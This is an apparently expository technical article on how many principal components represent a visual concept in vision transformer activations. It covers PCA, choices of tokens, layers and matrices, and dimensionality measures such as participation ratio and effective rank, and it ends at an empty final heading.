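# How Few Principal Components Suffice to Represent a Visual Concept in a Vision Transformer

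## Vision transformers, principal components and what it means for a few to suffice

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into a sequence of small squares and computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each square. Other programs use these vectors to classify images, outline objects or estimate depth. Researchers look in the vectors for concepts, which are properties of images that people can name or recognise, such as an object class, a colour, a size or the direction of the light. Several studies report that a single concept takes up only a handful of directions. Researchers usually count these with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The count depends on which vectors are analysed and on the purpose the retained directions must serve.

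### From an image to activations

The architecture comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who took the transformer, a design for processing text, and changed as little as possible to make it accept images. The first step cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. Each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned matrix turns that list into a vector of width $D$, the width that the network keeps through all its layers. $D$ is 768 in the Base model, 1,024 in Large and 1,280 in Huge. (The two 768s are a coincidence: the Base width comes from BERT, a language model.)

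The resulting vectors are the patch tokens. The network places one more vector, the class token, in front of them. This token starts out the same for every image and comes to hold information about the whole image as it passes through the layers. The network also adds a position embedding to every token, a learned vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. These embeddings carry no information about rows and columns at the start of training, so the network must learn the grid's layout from data.

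Each layer then updates all the tokens in two steps. In self-attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Several of these operations, called heads, run side by side, and a matrix combines their results. After that a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it:

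$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ stands for the tokens after layer $\ell$, MSA for multi-head attention and LN for a normalisation of each vector. After the last layer, the class token is normalised once more and represents the image. A classifier then turns it into a score for each class. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead works about as well, given a suitable learning rate.

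An activation is any of these vectors at any layer. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a Base-sized model that produces 261 tokens per image: 256 patch tokens, a class token and four registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. A thousand images therefore give 261,000 vectors of 768 coordinates at a single layer.

Four model families recur in this research. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs by matching each image in a batch to its caption. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which also learns from image-text pairs but is trained to score each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) used 142 million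 images without any text to train a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this method up to 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, and added a loss that stops the similarities between patches from degrading during long training.

The training objective affects what a given token is likely to encode. The matching losses of CLIP and SigLIP act on one pooled vector per image, whereas DINOv2 has one objective for the class token and another for the patch tokens. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) narrowed this difference by adding DINO-style objectives, including one on individual patches, for the last fifth of training.

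### Principal component analysis

Take $n$ activations $h^{(1)}, \dots, h^{(n)}$ and stack them as the rows of a matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts their mean $\mu$, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin, and then forms the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h^{(i)} - \mu)(h^{(i)} - \mu)^\top$$

whose entries record how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_D$ of $C$ are directions at right angles to one another that the matrix stretches without turning: $C v_j = \lambda_j v_j$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ equals the variance of the activations along $v_j$. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, these eigenvectors are the principal components.

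To keep only the first $k$, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V_k$ and project:

$$h_k = \mu + V_k V_k^\top (h - \mu)$$

The formula is easiest to follow from the right. Subtract the mean; $V_k^\top$ measures how far the point lies along each kept component; $V_k$ turns those $k$ numbers back into a vector of full width; then the mean goes back on. The result still has $D$ coordinates, but it can move in only $k$ directions. The variance explained is the share of the total spread that lies in the kept components:

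$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D}$$

The eigenvalues left out of the numerator add up to the mean squared distance between the activations and their projections onto the first $k$ components. No other flat $k$-dimensional surface makes that distance smaller. Several methods reduce the whole list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, to a single effective dimension, and they do not always give the same number.

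A three-dimensional example shows what the projection does. Suppose a cloud of points is shaped like a ruler held at an angle, with variance 9 along its length, 0.9 across its width and 0.1 through its thickness. One component explains 90 per cent of the variance and two explain 99 per cent. Take a point 3 units along the length, 1 across the width and 0.5 up through the thickness, measured from the ruler's centre. Keeping two components moves the point half a unit, onto the ruler's flat middle plane. Keeping only one moves it about 1.1 units, onto the long axis. In either case, two points that differ only in height above the plane end up in the same place, and no later computation on the projected points can separate them.

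### The shapes a concept can take

PCA counts flat directions, and whether that is the right thing to count depends on what a concept looks like inside the network.

The simplest way to represent a concept is with a single direction, where the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Fel and colleagues started from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network stores far more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each one a direction nearly at right angles to the others and using only a few at a time. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, on DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations. It learned a dictionary of 32,000 directions and could use eight per token. Some of the directions came in opposed pairs, such as left and right or white and black, and one component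 can represent both members of a pair, one at each end.

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) define a concept as a linear subspace, the set of all combinations of $d$ basis vectors, where $d$ may differ between concepts. They argue that nothing in a network restricts a concept to a single direction, and that splitting a three-dimensional concept into three one-dimensional ones fragments the explanation. They also argue that in the last layer, where only a linear classifier follows, subspaces are the most general structure the rest of the model can separate. For earlier layers, which feed into non-linear operations, they leave open the possibility of curved sets.

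A concept whose representations lie on a curve can need more principal components than its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to move along the curve. Suppose a network stores the direction of the light, an angle $\theta$ that can go all the way round, as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. These points form a circle, and its intrinsic dimension is one because a single number fixes a position on it. If the angles are spread evenly, the mean is the centre of the circle, the variance along each axis is ½ and the covariance between the axes is zero, so PCA finds two equal eigenvalues. A single component explains 50 per cent of the variance. Projecting onto the horizontal axis sends light from directly above and light from directly below to the same point, so two components are needed to distinguish every direction.

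The gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of components has no upper limit. If we add $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ as further coordinates, then $\cos 3\theta$ and $\sin 3\theta$, the curve still has intrinsic dimension one, but each added pair requires two more components of equal variance. A poor choice of images can also hide the curvature. If the angles cover only a sixth of the circle, the arc is almost straight and one component explains about 98 per cent of its variance.

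A similar gap appears in a real network, DINOv2. Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders at every layer to recover each token's position in the image. Position on a grid has two coordinates, but the decoders' vectors spread over many directions in the early layers and collapse to a plane only in the final ones. Linear decoders also become much less accurate at recovering the exact grid square after layer 8, so two directions may be enough to represent a patch's approximate position but evidently not its exact one.

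A concept might also be a convex region, a set that contains the straight line between any two of its members. Fel and colleagues propose that each activation is a sum of a few mixtures, for instance one among animals, one among positions and one among depths, and that each mixture lies between extreme points they call archetypes. The architecture gives some basis for this idea, since an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which always lies within the region they enclose. In their tests, mixtures of about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. They call this evidence preliminary, and another of their results does not fit easily with a single convex region, because straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the area where real tokens lie. They attribute this to movements made up of many small steps within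 the separate mixtures.

A region with $m$ corners spans at most $m - 1$ directions, so nine directions are enough for ten archetypes. PCA can find those directions but not the region's boundary, because an activation far outside the region can still lie in the same subspace.

### One concept and the whole cloud

The number of directions that one concept occupies is distinct from the number that all activations occupy together. Objects, colours, positions and lighting all contribute to the variance in a PCA of tokens from varied photographs. PCA ranks components by how much of this total variance each explains, so one component can blend several concepts, and a concept can appear mainly in low-ranked components.

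In the last layers of DINOv2, for example, position fills a plane. But when Fel and colleagues ran PCA on the tokens of single images, position showed up around the third to fifth components. The top two components would therefore mostly miss it, and covering it would take about five leading components, even though position has only two dimensions.

The component counts for separate concepts also don't add up to the dimension of the space. In a dictionary of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, many directions have to share the same dimensions. Each concept can therefore need only a few components even when the activations as a whole fill most of the space. To measure one concept, a researcher needs activations in which that concept varies while everything else stays fixed or averages out.

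### Sufficient for what

Even with the right activations, how few components suffice depends on what they are used for. To test whether they suffice to reconstruct the activations, researchers measure the variance explained. To test whether they suffice to identify the concept, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the concept from the projected activations. To test whether they suffice to preserve the model's output, researchers replace $h$ with $h_k$ inside the network, run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

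The ruler-shaped cloud shows how these can differ. Suppose half the images are lit from the left and lie on average 0.3 units above the middle plane, while the other half are lit from the right and lie on average 0.3 units below it. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 through the thickness, so the total variance in that direction is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1, as before. Position along the length and width is unrelated to the light. The first two components therefore retain 99 per cent of the cloud's variance but no information about the direction of the light. The third component explains only 1 per cent of the variance, but a threshold at zero on it sorts more than 99 in 100 images correctly if the scatter within each group is bell-shaped.

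Whether a few components preserve the model's output is a separate question. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, $w \cdot h$. Each component contributes $(w \cdot v_j)\,(v_j \cdot (h - \mu))$ to the score. If $w$ has no weight along the third component, the first two preserve the score perfectly, though a probe on the full activations will still find a light direction that the model doesn't use. If $w$ has a very large weight along the third component, leaving it out can ruin the score even when the first two explain 99 per cent of the variance.

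Vielhaben and colleagues build on this kind of sum. In the last layer, they split a class score into one contribution from each concept subspace and one from the remaining space. These contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from a constant. The split works only if everything after that layer is linear. In earlier layers, the only way to learn how the discarded components affected the output is to run the network without them.

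The number of components needed to identify a concept also depends on how precisely it must be identified. On the circle of light directions, one component separates left from right, and the full angle takes two. Components that suffice may still not be necessary, because removing them may not destroy the ability to identify the concept. If a network stored the left-right direction of the light in each of two components, either would be enough to identify it, and after one was deleted, a probe on the remaining components would work as well as before.

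## Choosing which activations to decompose

To count a concept's components with PCA, a researcher first has to choose which vectors form the rows of the matrix, and that choice can largely determine the count. In the same network, the size of an object could appear to need one component, two, or several hundred, depending on the rows.

### Patch tokens, class token or average

Patch tokens suit a concept that occupies part of the image, such as an object or a texture, because the researcher can keep only the tokens that cover it. Keeping all of them would also include the sky, the pavement and whatever else is in view. The class token isn't tied to a position in the grid, so it is a natural choice for a property of the whole scene, such as the direction of the light.

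Many researchers average the patch tokens instead, which dilutes the signal from small objects. Suppose a ball covers 10 of an image's 196 patches and shifts each of their tokens by a vector $a$. The average moves by only 10/196 of $a$, or about 5 per cent. Averaging also shrinks unrelated variation. This variation would fall to about 7 per cent of its size in a single token if the patches varied independently, but they don't. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, predicted DINOv2 patch activations from other patches in the same image and found that neighbouring patches explained more of the variance than the same number drawn at random. Because patches in an image are related, the 980 patch tokens from five photographs carry much less information about how images vary than 980 tokens from 980 photographs would.

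For CLIP, another option is to decompose the vector that the model compares with captions, which is the class token after normalisation and one more matrix multiplication. Both operations can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the number of components needed may differ before and after them.

### Three matrices for the same concept

Researchers can build at least three different matrices and call each "the concept". In an imaginary network, size moves an activation along a single direction, by −1 for a small object, 0 for a medium one and +1 for a large one. Background, colour and pose move the activation along ten other directions, all perpendicular, with a variance of 1 in each and no relation to size.

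The simplest choice is to decompose a matrix of all the activations from images that show the concept. If the images contain equal numbers of small, medium and large objects, for example, size has a variance of 2/3 out of a total of 10.67, or about 6 per cent. Size ranks last of the eleven components, so a researcher has to keep all eleven to be sure of including it, and the count therefore reflects everything that varies in the images.

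A worse problem arises when the concept, such as a dog, is either present or absent in an image. If every image contains a dog, whatever the dogs have in common is the same in every row, so it becomes part of the mean, which PCA subtracts. The remaining components describe how pictures of dogs differ from one another, and they may not include the direction that separates dogs from everything else.

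The matrix of averages has one row for each value of the concept. For size, the rows are the mean activations of small, medium and large objects. Subtracting the overall mean from each row gives a concept factor. Differences in background and pose mostly cancel if there are enough images. With 100 images per size, leftover background variation makes up about 9 per cent of the expected variance among the three averages, and with 1,000, about 1 per cent. Averaging can't remove anything correlated with size in the image collection. If photographers tend to blur the background behind large objects, the average for "large" will also reflect the blur.

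Each row of the difference matrix is the activation for one image minus the activation for another that matches it in everything except the concept. In the imaginary network, subtracting the activation for a small object from the activation for a large one gives exactly 2 along the size direction for any shared background, so one component is enough. Pairs like these usually require rendered or edited images. If two photographs have unrelated backgrounds, subtracting their activations doubles the background variance instead of removing it.

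Matched differences also preserve how an effect varies with context. If enlarging an object changes the activation one way against grass and another way against sky, the differences spread over several directions, whereas averaging leaves only the typical effect.

Subtracting the mean from a matrix of averages removes what all the values share, which is the purpose, but subtracting it from a matrix of differences removes the concept itself. In the imaginary network, every row of differences is the same vector, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing. A researcher who wants the directions along which the concept moves activations should therefore leave the differences uncentred. Centring them instead shows how much the effect varies between contexts.

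### The ceiling on averages

The number of averages limits the number of components, however the network represents the concept. Let $m_1, \dots, m_n$ be the average activations for the $n$ values of a concept, $\bar m$ their mean, and $f_j = m_j - \bar m$ the concept factors. The factors add up to zero:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j = \sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j - n\bar m = 0$$

The last factor is therefore minus the sum of the others, $f_n = -(f_1 + \dots + f_{n-1})$. Substituting this into any combination of the factors gives

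$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j f_j = \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} (a_j - a_n)\, f_j$$

Every vector that the $n$ factors can form is thus a combination of $n - 1$ of them. The factors therefore span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, and PCA can't find variance outside that span. Similarly, two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane, even in a space of 768 dimensions.

The result also holds when the values have unequal numbers of images, provided the researcher subtracts the mean over all the images. The factors then sum to zero when each is weighted by the number of images with its value, and the rest of the argument is the same. The result fails if the mean comes from a different set of images, because the factors can then span $n$ dimensions.

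A concept with three values can therefore never need more than two components in this matrix. We learn nothing about the network from finding that small, medium and large need only two, since random vectors would give the same result. The count is informative when it falls well below the maximum, for instance if the averages for 100 colours lay almost entirely in ten dimensions. The same is true of any measured dimension of a labelled concept.

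The ceiling can also make a concept look simpler than it is. For example, the curve built from the cosines and sines of $\theta$, $2\theta$ and $3\theta$ fills six dimensions, but a researcher who samples it at three lighting directions will find only two components. Finding all six takes at least seven lighting directions.

### One image at a time or all images together

When the rows are patch tokens, the researcher must also choose whether each image gets its own components or all images share one set. The two approaches give very different numbers of components. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) compared them on the last-layer tokens of 14 models, using 1,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

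For the per-image count, they took the matrix $X_i$ of one image's tokens and found the directions that best reconstruct it, by singular value decomposition. This amounts to PCA without subtracting the mean. They then counted how many directions it takes to hold 95 or 99 per cent of the energy, the sum of the squared entries of $X_i$. For the shared count, they pooled the tokens of all the images, computed a single set of components, and measured how much of each image's energy the first $d$ of them retain:

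$$E_i(d) = \frac{\lVert X_i V_d \rVert^2}{\lVert X_i \rVert^2}$$

In both cases they reported the 99th percentile, the number of dimensions enough for about 99 per cent of the images. In the table, DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and MAE, the masked autoencoder, learned by filling in hidden patches. The first five models learned from labelled images.

| Model | Width | 95%, per image | 95%, shared | 99%, per image | 99%, shared |
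|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 192 | 7 | 71 | 52 | 154 |
| CaiT-S24 | 384 | 61 | 302 | 121 | 359 |
| DeiT-Small | 384 | 89 | 324 | 146 | 369 |
| Swin-Small | 768 | 15 | 495 | 33 | 691 |
| ViT-Large | 1,024 | 39 | 694 | 115 | 933 |
| DINO Small | 384 | 101 | 336 | 152 | 373 |
| DINO Base | 768 | 109 | 624 | 165 | 731 |
| DINOv2 Base | 768 | 67 | 606 | 146 | 704 |
| DINOv2 Large | 1,024 | 93 | 813 | 173 | 940 |
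| MAE Base | 768 | 34 | 235 | 113 | 585 |
| MAE Large | 1,024 | 38 | 268 | 120 | 765 |
| MAE Huge | 1,280 | 58 | 371 | 164 | 977 |
| CLIP Base | 768 | 60 | 502 | 135 | 704 |
| CLIP Large | 1,024 | 89 | 713 | 181 | 945 |

In DINOv2 Base, 67 directions are enough for almost any single image at the 95 per cent threshold, but a shared set that works for almost all images needs 606 of the 768 available. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to "subspace rotation", meaning that each image occupies a small subspace whose orientation varies from image to image. In an extreme case, each of 100 images could occupy two dimensions perpendicular to those of every other image. Each image would then need only two components, but the shared set would need 200.

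The counting method widens the gap. The shared components have a fixed order, and Tian and colleagues counted how many an image needs, starting from the first. If an image's tokens all lay along component 300, the image would need one dimension of its own but 300 shared ones, even though the first 299 would contribute nothing to representing it.

The per-image numbers also have an upper limit, because an image with 196 patch tokens can't span more than 196 dimensions, whatever the width of the model. The 121 dimensions that CaiT-S24 needs for 99 per cent of the energy are 62 per cent of that maximum, which makes the result less impressive.

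Not subtracting the mean also affects the results. The matrix that Tian and colleagues decomposed equals the covariance matrix plus $\mu\mu^\top$, so the mean counts as a direction and can dominate the others. In all three MAE models, a single shared dimension holds 80 per cent of the energy for almost every image. A mean vector whose squared length is four times the total variance would produce that figure. In that case, reaching 95 per cent of the energy would require only 75 per cent of the variance around the mean, and reaching 95 per cent of the variance would take more components.

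Neither count gives the dimension of a concept. The shared count covers everything in the photographs. A single image usually has only one direction of light and one kind of weather, so these properties hardly vary among its tokens and decomposing the image can't isolate them. A researcher has to compare images to find the directions that represent these properties, and those directions must be the same across images to count as one concept subspace.

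Tian and colleagues used the gap to explain why training a narrow network to copy the last-layer tokens of a wide one often fails. A 192-dimensional DeiT-Tiny reached 74.86 per cent accuracy on ImageNet by itself and 75.07 per cent when it also learned to copy its teacher, CaiT-S24. With an added matrix that expands its final tokens to 384 dimensions, it reached 75.41 per cent without copying and 76.61 per cent with it. A fixed matrix can't create new directions, so the expanded tokens still vary in at most 192 dimensions, fewer than the 302 in the table. So the student evidently gained from copying even though it couldn't reproduce 95 per cent of the teacher's energy.

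*When Vision Becomes Text* (Ou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging figure. It states that the top 30 directions usually hold about 40 to 70 per cent of the visual information. This range is for image tokens inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that accepts images, rather than for a vision transformer. Each token there has 4,096 coordinates. Ou and colleagues used the range as a rough upper limit on how much of the image tokens a prompt of about 30 text tokens can account for, since the prompt spans at most 30 dimensions and can't do better than the best 30 directions. They don't specify which layers or images the range comes from, and it covers everything in an image's tokens rather than one concept.

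### Patch position and outlier tokens

Some of the variation among patch tokens comes from each patch's position in the grid rather than from what the image shows. Mencattini and colleagues averaged DINOv2 activations over many images separately for each position, which should cancel most of the content, and then ran PCA on the averages. The result still resembled the image grid. They also found that nearby patches remain more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last. To make use of this dependence, they built Spatial-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that takes neighbouring patches into account.

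Position can be mistaken for part of a concept when the two are correlated. If most bird photographs have the bird in the middle, the average activation of the bird patches differs from that of the other patches partly because the bird patches are more central. A researcher can detect this by colouring each patch according to its value on a component. A component that encodes position produces the same smooth gradient, such as from left to right, on unrelated images.

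The usual correction is to subtract from each token the average for its position:

$$\tilde h_{i,p} = h_{i,p} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{j,p}$$

where $h_{i,p}$ is the token at position $p$ in image $i$. This removes whatever position adds to every image alike. It leaves any effect of position that depends on the content, and it takes away part of any concept that has a regular place, such as sky at the top of the frame. Showing the object at every position equally often avoids that loss but requires control over the images.

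The other contaminant is a small number of patch tokens whose vectors are much longer than the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) found these tokens mainly in background areas with little information and concluded that the network reuses them for internal computation. Register tokens give the network somewhere else to do this computation.

Even a few such tokens can dominate a PCA, because variance depends on squared length. Suppose 2 per cent of the tokens have length 10 and all point the same way, while the others have length 1 and average out to zero. The long tokens contribute 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the mean squared length, and the ordinary ones contribute 0.98. After centring, the first component accounts for about two thirds of the variance. The components then need to capture only about 85 per cent of the ordinary tokens' variance to reach 95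 per cent of the total, so the outliers make the activations look simpler than they are.

Outliers of this kind show up as isolated patches with extreme values on an early component, often in an empty part of the image, and as a separate group in a histogram of token norms. A researcher can drop the outlier tokens, scale all tokens to the same norm, or use a model trained with registers. Such a model outputs the registers in the same list as the patch tokens, so the researcher has to leave the registers out of the matrix.

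### Choosing a layer

The number of components also changes with depth. In *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification*, Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) counted how many components are needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance at each layer of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP 2. The number peaks in the middle layers of DINOv2, while CLIP and SigLIP 2 each have two peaks, one of them in the middle layers.

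Their inputs were greyscale images made from recordings such as heartbeats and sensor readings. They cut each recording into segments, stacked the segments into an image, and averaged the image's tokens at each layer. The counts are averages over the 128 datasets of a standard archive. These images contain no objects or scenes, so the same networks could peak at different layers on photographs. The ceiling on centred vectors applies here too, so a set of 16 recordings, the size of the archive's smallest training sets, can't give more than 15 components. That limits the height of the curves, but the ceiling is the same at every layer, so it can't create a peak by itself.

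Roschmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on every layer to tell the recordings apart. The best layers coincided with the peak in the number of components in DINOv2, and with the first of the two peaks in CLIP and SigLIP 2. A researcher who chooses the layer with the fewest components may therefore choose one that has lost the distinctions of interest.

For photographs, the best layer probably depends on the concept. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) assigned words to individual neurons in each of the 12 layers of four vision transformers, based on the images that activated each neuron most. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, while objects, animals and plants grew from a small share to a dominant one. In the first layer of a model trained on labelled images, 19 neurons were assigned the word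 "green". In DINOv2, places and activities were most common in the middle layers.

This suggests looking for colour early and for object classes late, but it doesn't show that colour is missing from late activations. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the outputs of each layer's MLP, which the transformer adds to a token that already carries the results of earlier layers. Information about colour can persist in that token even if no late neuron responds mainly to colour. Labels for single neurons also miss concepts that lie along a combination of coordinates, which PCA can find.

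The best layer depends on whether the vector is the class token or the average of all tokens. When Roschmann and colleagues switched from the average to the class token, CLIP's best layer moved from 14 to 18 and its accuracy fell from 81.6 to 78.6 per cent. DINOv2's best layer moved from 15 to 17, and its accuracy fell from 80.0 to 79.1 per cent. Comparing the two kinds of vector at one fixed layer would therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

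## Counting components from the variance spectrum

PCA turns the chosen matrix into a list of eigenvalues, and a researcher must decide how many of them matter. In real activations, the eigenvalues usually shrink gradually without reaching zero, so counting the non-zero ones tends to give the largest number the matrix allows. Researchers use several other measures, which can give very different numbers for the same spectrum.

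### Several measures of one spectrum

Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 10, so the components explain 60, 30, 5, 3 and 2 per cent of the variance. A common measure is the smallest number of components that together explain a chosen share of the variance. Here the first two explain 90 per cent and the first three explain 95 per cent.

The participation ratio needs no threshold. It divides the square of the sum by the sum of the squares:

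$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} = \frac{100}{45.38} \approx 2.2$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue hardly changes this ratio but raises the rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) by one, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

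The stable rank is the total divided by the largest eigenvalue, 10/6 or about 1.7. The entropy-based effective rank starts from the shares $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$ and measures how evenly they divide the total:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big) = e^{1.00} \approx 2.7$$

Some researchers apply this last formula to the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. That gives 4.0 for the same data, so "effective rank" can refer to more than one measure.

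One formula covers all of these except the threshold counts:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_j p_j^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the rank, which is 5 here. The formula approaches the entropy-based rank as $q$ approaches 1, equals the participation ratio at $q = 2$, and approaches the stable rank as $q$ approaches infinity. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the largest components. $N_q$ never increases with $q$, so for any spectrum the stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the entropy-based rank.

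The numbers are close in this example because two components dominate and the list is short. They differ more when the spectrum has a long tail. The table also includes a spectrum in which one component accounts for half the variance and 500 others share the rest equally. The table's last column shows the original five eigenvalues after noise adds 0.01 to the variance in each of 768 directions.

| Measure | Five eigenvalues | One large, 500 small | Five eigenvalues plus noise |
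|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Participation ratio | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Entropy-based rank | 2.7 | 45 | 62 |
| Components for 90% | 2 | 401 | 592 |
| Components for 95% | 3 | 451 | 680 |

The long-tailed cloud can correctly be said to have two dimensions or 451, depending on the counting method. Only the threshold counts correspond to a definite set of components to keep. The cloud's participation ratio is 4.0, but its first four components hold barely more than half its variance. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping as many components as the participation ratio typically explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

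A threshold count also has a weakness, because a small change in the threshold can change the count. In the five-eigenvalue example, the first three components together explain exactly 95 per cent of the variance. Raising the threshold to 96 per cent makes the count four, and raising it to 99 per cent makes it five.

### Noise and sample size

Each noisy direction in the table has only a twentieth of the variance of the smallest real component, but there are 768 of them. Together they add 7.68 to a total variance of 10, so a threshold count must include most of them to reach 95 per cent. The stable rank and the participation ratio change much less.

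A trained vision transformer normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same image, so noise here mostly means unrelated variation that averaging has not removed. Suppose a concept has ten values whose averages lie on a line, with a variance of 1. Leftover differences in background add a total variance of 0.1, spread evenly over the nine components that ten averages can have. The first component then explains about 92 per cent of the variance, and five are needed to reach 95 per cent. With more images per value, the background variance would shrink and the first component alone would reach 95 per cent.

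Having too few images can also push a count down. Chun and colleagues show this for the participation ratio, and the reason is easiest to see from another way of writing it:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[(h \cdot h')^2\right]}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the centred activations for two images drawn independently, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all possible images. In a high-dimensional cloud, two activations rarely point in similar directions, so the denominator is small. The usual calculation on $P$ images pairs every image with every image, including itself, and an activation always points in the same direction as itself. These self-pairs make up $1/P$ of the total and inflate the denominator. If all the activations have the same length, the result is

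$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

With 100 images, a true value of 50 is estimated as about 33 and a true value of 500 as about 83, so a tenfold difference between two concepts would shrink to a factor of about 2.5. With 1,000 images, the estimates would be about 48 and 333.

Chun and colleagues' formula has a third term, $1/Q$, because a brain recording captures only $Q$ of a region's many neurons. Researchers studying a network can read every coordinate, so they need to correct only for the limited number of images. The correction omits every term that uses an image twice where it should appear once. It recovered the known dimension of synthetic data, and in brain recordings and a language model's activations it gave values that didn't depend on the sample size.

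Chun and colleagues also remove noise by recording the response to each stimulus twice and multiplying the responses in one recording by those in the other. Noise that is independent between the recordings then averages out. For concept averages, a researcher could get a similar pair by averaging two separate sets of images for each value of the concept. These corrections apply to the participation ratio, but a 95 per cent count needs other checks.

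### Checking a count

To estimate how large the eigenvalues become by chance, the researcher shuffles the entries within each column of the activation matrix, independently of the other columns. Each coordinate keeps its variance but loses its relation to the others. The researcher then counts the components whose eigenvalues exceed the largest eigenvalue from the shuffled copies.

Suppose the eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 came from 100 activations, each with 100 coordinates of variance 0.1. Random-matrix theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data would be about 0.1 × (1 + √(100/100))² = 0.4, so three components pass. If the same eigenvalues came from 1,000 activations, the limit would fall to about 0.17 and all five would pass.

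Shuffling the labels makes more sense for concept averages. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "small", "medium" and "large" among the images, recomputes the averages and repeats this many times. If the real averages vary no more than the shuffled ones, their spectrum reflects variation between images that averaging didn't remove. Passing either test shows only that a component explains more variance than expected by chance. A component that reflects the background would also pass if that background appeared more often with one size than with the others.

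Resampling shows how much the count depends on the particular images. A researcher can draw many subsets of them, count the components in each and report the range. For the worked spectrum, where three components reach exactly 95 per cent, some subsets would give three and others four. In a common variant that Chun and colleagues mention, the researcher plots the dimension against subset size and looks for the point where the curve levels off. If the curve is still rising at the full sample size, the true value is probably higher. With patch tokens, the subsets should consist of whole images, because tokens from one image are related.

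Two halves of the data can give the same number of components but different directions. To check, the researcher computes $k$ components from each half, as the columns of $V$ and $W$, and takes the singular values of $V^\top W$, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The subspaces are nearly identical if all the angles are near 0° and nearly orthogonal if all are near 90°. Two random planes in 768 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.05, or angles of about 87°, so even moderate agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

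Comparing whole subspaces is better than comparing single components. The fourth and fifth eigenvalues, 0.3 and 0.2, are close, so a small change in the sample can rotate their components into each other without moving the plane they span. On a circle of light directions, where the two eigenvalues are equal, the individual components are arbitrary and only the plane is meaningful. The halves can also be chosen to differ. If one contains indoor scenes and the other outdoor scenes, small angles between their subspaces would show that size occupies the same directions in both.

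### Concept factors in pretrained models

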